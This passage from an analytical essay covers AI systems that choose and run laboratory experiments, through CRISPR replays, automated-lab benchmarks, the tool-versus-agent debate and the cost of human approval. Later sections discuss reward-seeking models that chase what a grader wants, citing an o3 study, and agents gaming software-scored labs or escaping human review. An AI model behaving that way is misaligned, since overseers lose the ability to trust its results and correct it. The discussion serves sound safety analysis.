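*Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by replaying investigations other scientists had already completed. It uses CRISPR screens, in which biologists alter thousands of genes, one per cell, to see which ones affect something of interest, such as whether the cells survive. The genes that do are called hits. Because a screen of the whole genome tests nearly every gene, its records show what a learner would have found whichever genes it chose to test first.

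The researchers collected 1,389 screens and reserved 20 of the more recent ones for the final test. In each replay, a learner chooses 100 genes per round for ten rounds and finds out after each round which are hits. Their model, AssayFormer, first learned to predict hits from partial results, then trained by reinforcement learning on complete replays. It was rewarded only for hits beyond those that a version without access to the results would have found, so it had to learn to use the feedback.

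| Method | Hits compared with random choice | Share of all hits found |
|---|---|---|
| BioBO, which starts fresh with each screen | 2.59 times | 12.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro without seeing results | 4.38 times | 22.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 times | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.81 times | 25.2% |
| AssayFormer | 4.83 times | 23.2% |
| Gemini for three rounds, then AssayFormer | 5.67 times | 27.7% |

AssayFormer alone did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but combining the two approaches clearly improved performance. A language model starts with a lot of biological knowledge, so its early choices are good, but Gemini did only slightly worse without access to the experimental results. AssayFormer starts with less knowledge and makes better use of the results. In a screen for genes involved in inflammation, it found 11 hits in the fourth round with access to the earlier results and 7 without it.

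The skill also carried over to new kinds of screen. When Edwards and colleagues removed every training screen of the type they were testing, AssayFormer's score fell only from 4.83 to 4.59. Adding more training screens kept improving the model, but making it larger hardly helped. In a separate test, they trained a 27-billion-parameter language model on the same records, and its score rose from 2.65 to 3.69.

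This is the best evidence so far that results from real experiments can teach a model how to choose experiments. People still set the question, however, and the tests replayed old screens rather than directing new ones. In effect, the researchers turned finished experiments into a simulator that they could reset. That works because the screens were nearly complete, but published electrolyte records cover only the materials that somebody decided to make, so a model that chose a different composition would get no result.

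### Hundreds of thousands of proposals

AI can propose experiments much faster than laboratories can run them. According to 机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026), Anthropic's Claude generated 318,000 protein designs in 64 hours. After computer screening, a laboratory tested 211 of them, and 17 bound to their target well enough to meet a preset standard. Anthropic cautioned that a binding protein is still far from a usable treatment against a toxin.

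A success rate of 8% among the tested designs may be very good for this kind of problem. But only about one design in 1,500 got a real result, and a proxy scored the rest. If developers trained the next model on the 211 results, all of its training data would come from designs the proxy had scored highly. They would learn where the proxy's scores were too high, but not which good designs it had rejected. Testing some designs with uncertain proxy scores would help find those, but would lower the success rate.

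The ratio is even more extreme for superconductors. 赵 (2026), in *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性*, describes an AI agent called ElementsClaw that screened 2.4 million crystal structures in 28 hours of graphics-processor time and picked out 68,000 possible superconductors. Researchers have made four of them, and all four superconduct, at temperatures up to 6.5 kelvin, far below the 77 kelvin at which liquid nitrogen boils. 赵 does not say how many candidates the researchers tried and failed to make, and data on such failures would be valuable for training. In both projects, people had decided what kind of thing to look for.

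Agents can also learn a lot from very few laboratory experiments. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents control of equipment that deposits thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a common battery material. The agents kept a written explanation of the process and revised it after each result. In 18 experiments, they made highly crystalline films and found that crystals begin to form abruptly above a certain temperature and grow best between 650 and 690 °C.

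Eighteen results would be useless to a curriculum generator. They were enough here because the agents started with general knowledge of materials and people had given them a narrow question. The approach resembles choosing tests by expected information gain, although the agents reasoned in words.

### Noise, drift and breakdowns

In the first round of GPT-5's project, results for copies of the same mixture could vary by more than 40%. With four copies of each, a mixture that was really 10% better than another would have scored lower more than a third of the time. After Ginkgo's staff reformulated the ingredients, the typical variation fell to 17%, and the better mixture would have scored lower about one time in five.

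Random errors like these average out over enough attempts, but a real laboratory also has consistent errors. The small wells in Ginkgo's plates let in less oxygen than the larger tubes. The mixture that made protein most cheaply in the tubes yielded 3.04 grams per litre there but only 0.29 in the plates. Another yielded 0.78 in the plates, but its protein cost $466 per gram in the tubes. A model trained only on plate results would have learned to select the wrong mixtures for the tubes. The researchers found the discrepancy because they retested the best candidates in both.

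Equipment also changes over time. AISLE (AI Scientists' Last Exam) is a benchmark in which models direct real automated laboratories. Its first round involved 4,079 experiments at two sites. In one test, a pipetting machine gradually began to deliver the wrong amount of liquid. The models noticed the errors and adjusted their instructions to compensate, but they rarely identified the machine as the cause or requested recalibration, as 机器之心 reports. A model trained in such a laboratory might learn to request 10% too much liquid and would then get the wrong mixture from a machine that worked properly, a problem much like the sim-to-real gap but between two real laboratories.

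GPT-5.5 scored 41.19 out of 100, the highest of the models that completed every part of the benchmark. AISLE's developers want to use the laboratories for training as well as testing. They pair each laboratory with a simulator, where a model can practise cheaply, and use the real results to correct the simulator.

Breakdowns cause a different problem, because a missing result can be mistaken for a bad one. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that a jammed rack or a spilled sample can stop the A-Lab's robots at night until a graduate student logs in to fix it. Suppose a thick ingredient sometimes clogs the equipment, and the software records each clogged run as a yield of zero. A learner would treat the ingredient as harmful to the yield and stop using it.

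Some mistakes come from the AI. Two of the 480 plates in GPT-5's six rounds had serious design errors. On one, a faulty unit conversion left every well with only glucose and ribose, so the plate produced no protein. Training on those zero yields without noting the error would have wrongly counted against both ingredients.

*Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) describes sensible protections. A fixed program rejects any experiment with a missing or out-of-range setting before the experiment uses instrument time. The software also monitors for instruments that stop producing data, and it checks the quality of each set of measurements before scoring it. This check should test whether the instrument was working, not whether the result looked plausible, or it would discard results that are surprising but real.

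*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) introduces Google Research's VERID, which runs each procedure in a simulated copy of the laboratory before the robots attempt it. The copy tracks where everything is and how much liquid each container holds, so it can detect a plan to use liquid that isn't there. Simulators have a more modest role here because they only have to predict what the equipment can do, not how the experiment will turn out.

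A single score may also leave out most of what an experiment revealed. In optics, a laser beam could reach the right brightness and still have the wrong shape. *OPERA* (2026) describes a system for optical experiments that shows the agent which physical conditions it has failed to meet, and by how much. This feedback resembles the step-by-step rewards in SciDisco and should help an agent learn more from each experiment. Because an agent could learn to satisfy the feedback without doing the task, the system measures success against a separate reference that the agent never sees.

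### Which sciences come closest to a simulator?

Among the natural sciences, cell-free biology probably comes closest to making the laboratory a training environment. Researchers can describe each mixture as a list of ingredients and amounts, robots can test thousands in parallel, and a fluorescent protein makes scoring automatic. Each reaction starts with fresh ingredients, though batches of cell extract differ. The main weakness is that success may not carry over to other proteins or extracts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) notes that its results are for one protein and one type of cell extract. When Smith and colleagues used one of their best mixtures to make twelve other proteins, they detected nine, only six of them in large amounts.

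The tasks in AISLE's first round are even faster. They include mixing dyes to match a colour and working out an acid's strength from how it absorbs light. The 4,079 experiments took 46,626 minutes of running time, or about 11 minutes each. At that speed, 10,000 attempts would take less than three months on equipment that ran one experiment at a time. The developers chose these exercises partly because they are cheap, quick and repeatable, and chemists already know how to do them.

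Materials science experiments vary in how closely they resemble a simulation. Robots handle thin films and simple powders well, and software can adjust a furnace as easily as a simulator setting. Fedus's team found that even a small laboratory soon produced more data than its scientists could interpret, so experiments weren't always the bottleneck. But a sulfide electrolyte that needs two weeks in a furnace is much less like a simulation, and people still argue about what the measurements mean.

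Medicine is even further from being able to use real experiments as a training environment. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) describe biomedical tests as slow, costly and only partly informative, and argue that AI must learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback. Running more tests in parallel doesn't shorten the delay. If a trial takes five years, a learner can respond to its results only twice in a decade, even if ten thousand patients join at once.

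### Agents that propose their own questions

In all of these laboratories, people set the problem that the AI worked on. The survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly concludes that earlier systems closed parts of the experimental cycle in particular laboratories but did not work as general scientists on their own.

A quantum-physics laboratory has gone somewhat further. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that filled the roles of a research group. GPT-5.6 generated research proposals, and GPT-6 acted as principal investigator. GPT-6 Astra did calculations on a supercomputer, Claude Fable 5 ran the instruments, and Claude Opus 5 managed the work.

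People built the apparatus, described its capabilities to the agents and set limits on voltage and power. They also gave each agent its task and the criteria for judging its work. The agents proposed what to investigate within those bounds. This is close to King's Level 4, where a system forms its own questions inside a field that people have chosen.

The instructions for each new search ruled out the mechanisms that earlier projects had explored. This is a simple way to avoid repetition, but it doesn't make the proposals important. Unlike a citation predictor, an experiment can show whether a proposed effect exists, but it can't show whether the effect was worth looking for. If GPT-6 tended to approve trivial questions, successful experiments wouldn't correct that tendency.

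## Does the gap push toward autonomous agents?

If simulators can't supply science with problems, AI systems may have to find them in real laboratories, as autonomous agents. The argument for this has four steps:

1. An AI that keeps making discoveries beyond human ability needs an endless supply of new problems that it can learn from.
2. Simulators can't provide that supply for sciences that depend on experiments.
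3. The problems must therefore come from real experiments, each chosen in the light of earlier results.
4. Agents choose and run such experiments better than people who use non-agentic systems.

Competition would then favour agents, because laboratories that used them would make discoveries faster than those that didn't. Silver and Sutton, both leading researchers in reinforcement learning, come closest to making the whole argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025).

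### An endless supply of problems

Hughes and colleagues start by defining a superhuman AI as one that can do a wide range of tasks better than any human. People build up knowledge through open-ended invention, continually producing things that are both new and learnable, so a superhuman AI must be able to do this too. A model trained once on a fixed collection of text can't keep inventing this way, because an observer who has learned the whole collection will eventually stop being surprised by the model's output.

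One objection is that any AI trains on a finite amount of data, so in principle somebody could collect it all beforehand. Hughes and colleagues accept this but doubt that anyone could do it efficiently. What counts as new depends on what the system has already produced, so it has to keep adapting. Their model for this process is the scientific method, in which people form a hypothesis from what they know, test it and add the result to their knowledge.

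Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a system that proves mathematical theorems. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. Silver and Sutton expect an improving learner to quickly outgrow any fixed procedure for generating data.

This step is reasonable for a system that is meant to keep inventing forever, but most laboratories want less than that. AlphaFold solved its problem without an endless supply of new problems, and finding one better electrolyte wouldn't require that either. For practical purposes, a supply that ran out after thirty years would be as useful as an endless one.

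### Real experiments, one after another

Silver and Sutton list OpenAI's cube-turning hand among the successes of an "era of simulation". They say that agents trained this way never progressed from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vaguely defined rewards. Curriculum generators' trouble with slow experiments and hidden facts supports this claim. But in one of their own examples, an agent searching for a stronger material gets its reward from a materials simulator. A safer claim, that simulators can't be the only source of problems, is enough for the argument to continue.

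The third step is about choosing each experiment in light of earlier ones. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* collects statistical results on how much a learner gains by doing this. Suppose a film crystallises only above a certain temperature, somewhere in a range of 256 degrees, and a chemist wants to find that temperature to within one degree. Testing every degree takes 255 experiments. Repeatedly halving the range, as in the search for a contaminated sample, takes 8. In general, locating the threshold to within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the range takes about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ experiments instead of about $1/\varepsilon$.

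If each experiment takes a week, however, halving takes eight weeks, while a laboratory with 255 furnaces could finish in one. A laboratory with 15 furnaces could divide the range into 16 parts each week and finish in two weeks, with 30 experiments. Most laboratories will want to run some experiments in parallel to save time, and use the results to reduce how many more they need.

Following a fixed rule, such as halving a range, doesn't require an agent. Ding and colleagues found nine systems that ran a complete research loop by themselves, but only one, CAMEO, had an external check that validated the results inside the loop. CAMEO is a materials system from 2020 that predates language-model agents and chooses its next measurement by a statistical procedure. Their survey mostly covers computing research, so it is weak evidence about robotic laboratories. Still, CAMEO shows that a system can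 learn from a sequence of real experiments without anything like today's agents.

### The case for agents

Gwern takes the distinction between tools and agents from Holden Karnofsky, who introduced the idea of "tool AI". Tools and agents both calculate which action would score best by some measure. A tool then shows that action to a person, as Google Maps does with a route, while an agent carries it out. In electrolyte research, a tool would list ten promising recipes and an agent would make them.

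According to Gwern, agents have two advantages. They act faster and more effectively, because a person who must approve each step slows everything down. They also become more intelligent, because a system that is good at choosing actions can use the same skill to choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a hard question and which experiment to run next. Random robot-arm movements, for example, would include hardly any successful grips, so a model trained only on them would learn little about gripping. A model that controls the arm can try its best guess and then improve on it, which produces successes to learn from. Random mixtures of elements probably have the same problem, since few would conduct lithium well.

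Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and simply answer questions. As Gwern acknowledges, the proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to hold back. Such data is hard to get in a laboratory, where each lesson may require an experiment. The proof also compares only how well the two perform and leaves out the damage an agent could do by acting badly.

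Silver and Sutton are more concerned with where rewards come from. If experts score an experiment before anyone runs it, an AI can't learn to value an idea that the experts underrate. Silver and Sutton therefore want "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences. For example, someone who eats a cake can report how it tasted, but an expert who only reads the recipe has to guess. The study in which reviewers overrated AI research ideas until someone carried them out supports this view.

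They add that an AI trained only on the thinking of 300 years ago would have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, and that moving beyond Newton's physics required interaction with the real world.

These are good reasons for an AI to learn from experiments, but they don't show that the AI has to run them. A predictive model can train on the same results no matter who chose the experiments. People also supply the goals in Silver and Sutton's examples, such as better fitness or less carbon dioxide in the air. In the scheme they sketch, the user still has to choose and state a worthwhile goal. A neural network then selects which measurements to reward, and feedback on the user's satisfaction gradually corrects the network.

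### A scientist that doesn't act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a non-agentic system called "Scientist AI". One part generates theories that could explain the available data. The other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Developers would train the system to explain its data as well as possible, without rewarding it for making anything happen. In 2025 the system was only a research plan.

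Bengio and colleagues say that probabilistic predictions can be turned into experimental designs, so scientific discovery doesn't need reinforcement-learning agents. One way to do this is to choose experiments by expected information gain, which can be calculated from predictions alone. Suppose a pellet conducts badly for one of two equally likely reasons. Either the boundaries between its grains block the ions, or the ions move slowly through the crystal itself. A single crystal has no grain boundaries, so a chemist could measure one to help tell which reason is right. The system predicts a 90% chance that the single crystal conducts well if the boundaries are the cause, and a 20% chance if they aren't. A short program could calculate from these figures that the measurement would yield about 0.40 bits of information on average. It could rank thousands of possible experiments this way, and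 a chemist could approve the best ten.

Bengio and colleagues also want to keep the system from becoming an agent by accident. They would give it a fixed training objective that doesn't depend on interactions with the world. The system could also make each prediction as if it did not exist, so that it couldn't influence events to make its forecasts come true.

Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* instead divides research and other work into bounded services. One service might search the literature, another predict conductivities and a third plan a synthesis, and each would stop when its task was done. Together they could do much of a scientist's work without any one system pursuing a long-term goal. Gwern summarises Drexler's economic claim as saying that narrow tools will outcompete agents despite the benefits of agency.

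Gwern's best reply to both proposals is that choosing what to learn next is already a kind of agency. Gwern lists "optimal experiment design" among the actions that make a system more intelligent. On this view, the program that ranks experiments would be a very small agent. Bengio and colleagues can answer that agency comes in degrees. They suggest limiting how many subjects a system knows about, what it can do and how far ahead it can plan. A program that ranks the next experiment and then stops is limited in all these ways.

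Those limits do hinder research. Growing a single crystal might take a month and reveal nothing about conductivity by itself. A program that looked only one step ahead would score that month's work as zero, even though the crystal makes the informative measurement possible. An agent that planned several steps ahead could recognize the value of growing the crystal, but a chemist could too.

*Tools want to become agents* raises another difficulty. If people ask a tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the best plan may be to use the tool itself as an agent. A chemist who asked for the quickest way to a better electrolyte might be told to let the system control the laboratory. The chemist could refuse, but would knowingly be choosing a slower plan.

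*Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* responds to arguments like Drexler's by pointing out that anyone who can build well-behaved AI, with or without tools as components, could probably use the same methods to build badly behaved agents. Drexler wrote in a later post that he takes the importance of concerns about agents for granted. Science without agents may well be possible, but that won't stop a competitor from using them.

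### Can one system choose experiments and another run them?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose experiments, separately from their ability to carry them out. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words. A fixed coding agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one GPU and reports the results. The Researcher can't run experiments or see the code. The test has eight AI-research tasks, each limited to 40 hours of GPU time. One example task, published but not used in the test, is to select 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages.

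The main score compares how much processor time a model and a human expert need to reach the same result. A score of 2 means the model needs half as much. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for the experts.

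To test whether dividing the work held models back, Jaffe and Sherburn also had Opus 4.8 both choose and run the experiments. It scored 0.80 that way and 0.84 when it only chose them. The comparison is too noisy to rule out a moderate effect in either direction, but there is no sign that a model must run its own experiments to choose them well. Doing both jobs cost $101 per attempt, compared with $190 when the work was divided.

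So it seems possible to separate choosing what to do from doing it, at least in software. A project that paired GPT-5 with Ginkgo's robots divided the work in much the same way in a real laboratory.

Despite this separation, the Researcher is still an agent rather than a tool, because sending an instruction that another system will automatically carry out counts as taking an action. The Researcher has a goal and up to 120 hours to pursue it. It follows results as they arrive, cancels experiments that look unpromising and decides what to try next. Another AI screens every description before it reaches the coding agent, to keep the two roles apart, but no person has to approve anything.

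A non-agentic chooser would have to leave the decision to a person or a fixed program after each proposal. It would then depend heavily on good predictions. In a separate test, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments. Models have closed about half the gap between a simple guess (that the score won't change from the last experiment) and the limit set by random variation. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it by October 2030. A Scientist AI built on today's predictions would often misjudge which experiment was best.

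The tasks are also much tidier than laboratory science because each has a fast, reliable score that the Researcher can check as it works. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid this score on four tasks, one model's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and another's from 0.14 to 0.057, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see how much the result varied, while the strongest human experts measured this variation first. Failing to repeat experiments would be a serious fault in electrolyte research, where measurements of the same powder differ so widely.

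None of the 540 model submissions that were classified contained a component new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so the lack of novelty may partly reflect the tasks.

People posed every problem in TasteVal. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark comes closer to testing problem choice, with 92 pairs of proposals for AI-safety research. The preferred answer in each pair is the proposal that experienced researchers liked better, and Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with these answers 77% of the time. But nobody carried out both proposals to see which was worth more.

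### What an hour of approval costs

Gwern's argument that people slow things down rests on Amdahl's law, which states that speeding up one step of a process can't save more time than that step takes. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, removing the person can at most double its speed. In science, how much removing the person helps depends on how long the experiments take. The table's weekend column is for a request that arrives at 6 p.m. on Friday and waits 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday.

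| Length of experiment | Added by a one-hour approval | Added by a weekend's wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 600% | 37,800% |
| 20 hours | 5% | 315% |
| 7 days | 0.6% | 37.5% |

Without the one-hour approval, a laboratory could get through ten-minute experiments up to seven times as fast, but week-long experiments less than 1% faster. The case for removing people is therefore weaker when experiments are slow. Silver and Sutton similarly argue, in discussing safety, that the time needed for physical experiments "may provide a natural brake" on how fast AI improves itself.

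A laboratory can also get most of the benefit of an AI's choices while keeping a person in charge. Suppose good choices reduce a project from 40 week-long experiments, run one after another, to 20. This saves 20 weeks, and approving the 20 experiments takes 20 hours. The AI may also benefit from using the time while experiments run to think. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer during its experiments, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the true effect could be zero.

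Weekends are a manageable problem. The laboratory could pay someone to be on call, or a chemist could approve next week's experiments while this week's were still running, though the chemist would then be deciding without the latest results.

The argument for keeping people involved is weaker when many experiments run in parallel. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 week-long experiments at a time. If a chemist spends one hour approving the whole batch, the delay is still 0.6%, but each experiment gets only 3.6 seconds of attention. If each experiment gets an hour, approval takes 1,000 hours, or a full working week for 25 people. Even five minutes each would keep two people busy full-time. Approving experiments individually becomes impractical as their number grows, however slow the experiments are.

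The cost of approval can matter even when the delay doesn't. Jaffe and Sherburn price an expert's time at $119 an hour and a graphics processor's at $2.50. At those rates, an hour of expert approval costs about 285 times as much as a ten-minute computation, but adds 28% to the $420 cost of a week-long one. Many laboratory experiments cost far more than $420, so approval would usually add a smaller share.

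Batch approval is a reasonable compromise if people approve limits and a program checks each experiment against them. For instance, a chemist could specify the permitted elements and the highest furnace temperature. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose is better suited to dangers that are harder to write down. In their proposal, a Scientist AI estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high.

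People may still stop paying attention. A chemist who has approved fifty good batches might not read the fifty-first very carefully. Gwern gives the example of drivers who follow GPS directions without thinking. In chess, people once improved the play of the programs they worked with, but by about 2007 they were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes.

Competition therefore favours autonomous agents most in fields with short, cheap experiments, such as AI research, where curriculum generation also works best. The gap between simulators and real science is widest in fields with slow experiments, where laboratories have the least competitive reason to remove people. For a sulfide electrolyte that spends two weeks in a furnace, generating a curriculum is much harder, and removing people speeds up the work less.

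### Training in simulators also produces agents

Solving the problem with better simulators wouldn't avoid agents. OpenAI's hand, POET's walkers and the models Lorup trained to run simulated experiments are all agents, because training rewarded them for choosing actions that reached a goal. If the same approach worked for real science, it would produce agents that had learned to do research. Whether or not simulators are good enough to replace experiments, developers can instead use them to train non-agentic systems, as the work on Physics Olympiad questions showed.

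A successful curriculum might even make the agents harder to trust. Some researchers worry that training can produce reward-seekers, models that pursue whatever earns reward instead of the intended task. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

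An example shows why this could happen. Suppose 10,000 training updates are split evenly across environments. A habit that helps in only one environment can be reinforced by about 1,000 updates if there are 10 environments, but by only about 10 if there are 1,000. A habit of working out what the grader wants could help in every environment, so all 10,000 updates could reinforce it in either case. Curriculum generators are designed to provide variety, and those that write whole new worlds provide a lot of it.

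*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to reach a similar hypothesis, that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant by the end even if it is very rare at the start. In another toy experiment, described in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), training rewarded only the quality of an action, but a separate trait that tended to accompany quality also became more common. The trait couldn't spread if no action ever displayed it, so training that began with no reward-seeking would have none to spread.

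The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model, in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* but did not find the effect. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn found no cheating in the official submissions of the newest models they checked. They think this was partly because they designed the tasks and prompts to prevent it.

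Reward-seeking would be particularly harmful in a laboratory where software judges the results. The A-Lab's software probably misidentified some disordered compounds as new. An agent that had learned to seek high scores might keep making compounds like these, and its score would keep rising.

Silver and Sutton accept that agents that act for long periods give people fewer chances to step in. They argue that people can gradually correct a bad reward as they notice its effects, but don't guarantee that this will work. Slow experiments allow more time for such corrections but also delay the evidence that something is wrong.

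### Steering an open-ended system

Hughes and colleagues support building open-ended AI but describe steering it as an unsolved problem. Developers can at least try to change an ordinary agent's objective, but an open-ended system often has no well-defined objective to change and is unpredictable by design. In a subject as broad as all proteins, it might keep exploring useless ones. A good method of control would have to keep the system on useful subjects without stopping it from finding new ones, and alert people to discoveries they hadn't thought to look for.

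This problem doesn't depend entirely on agency. A non-agentic system that proposed an endless series of minor electrolyte questions would also need direction, but its mistakes would do less harm because somebody would have to act on them first. Hughes and colleagues consider open-ended systems more dangerous when they act immediately, and they want safety research to proceed alongside work on the systems.

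They also point out that a system can stop being open-ended for people if its products become too complicated for them to learn from. That would undermine human approval as well. If a system proposed 1,000 experiments based on a theory that nobody in the laboratory understood, a chemist could approve the batch within an hour but would have little idea which experiments were important and which dangerous.
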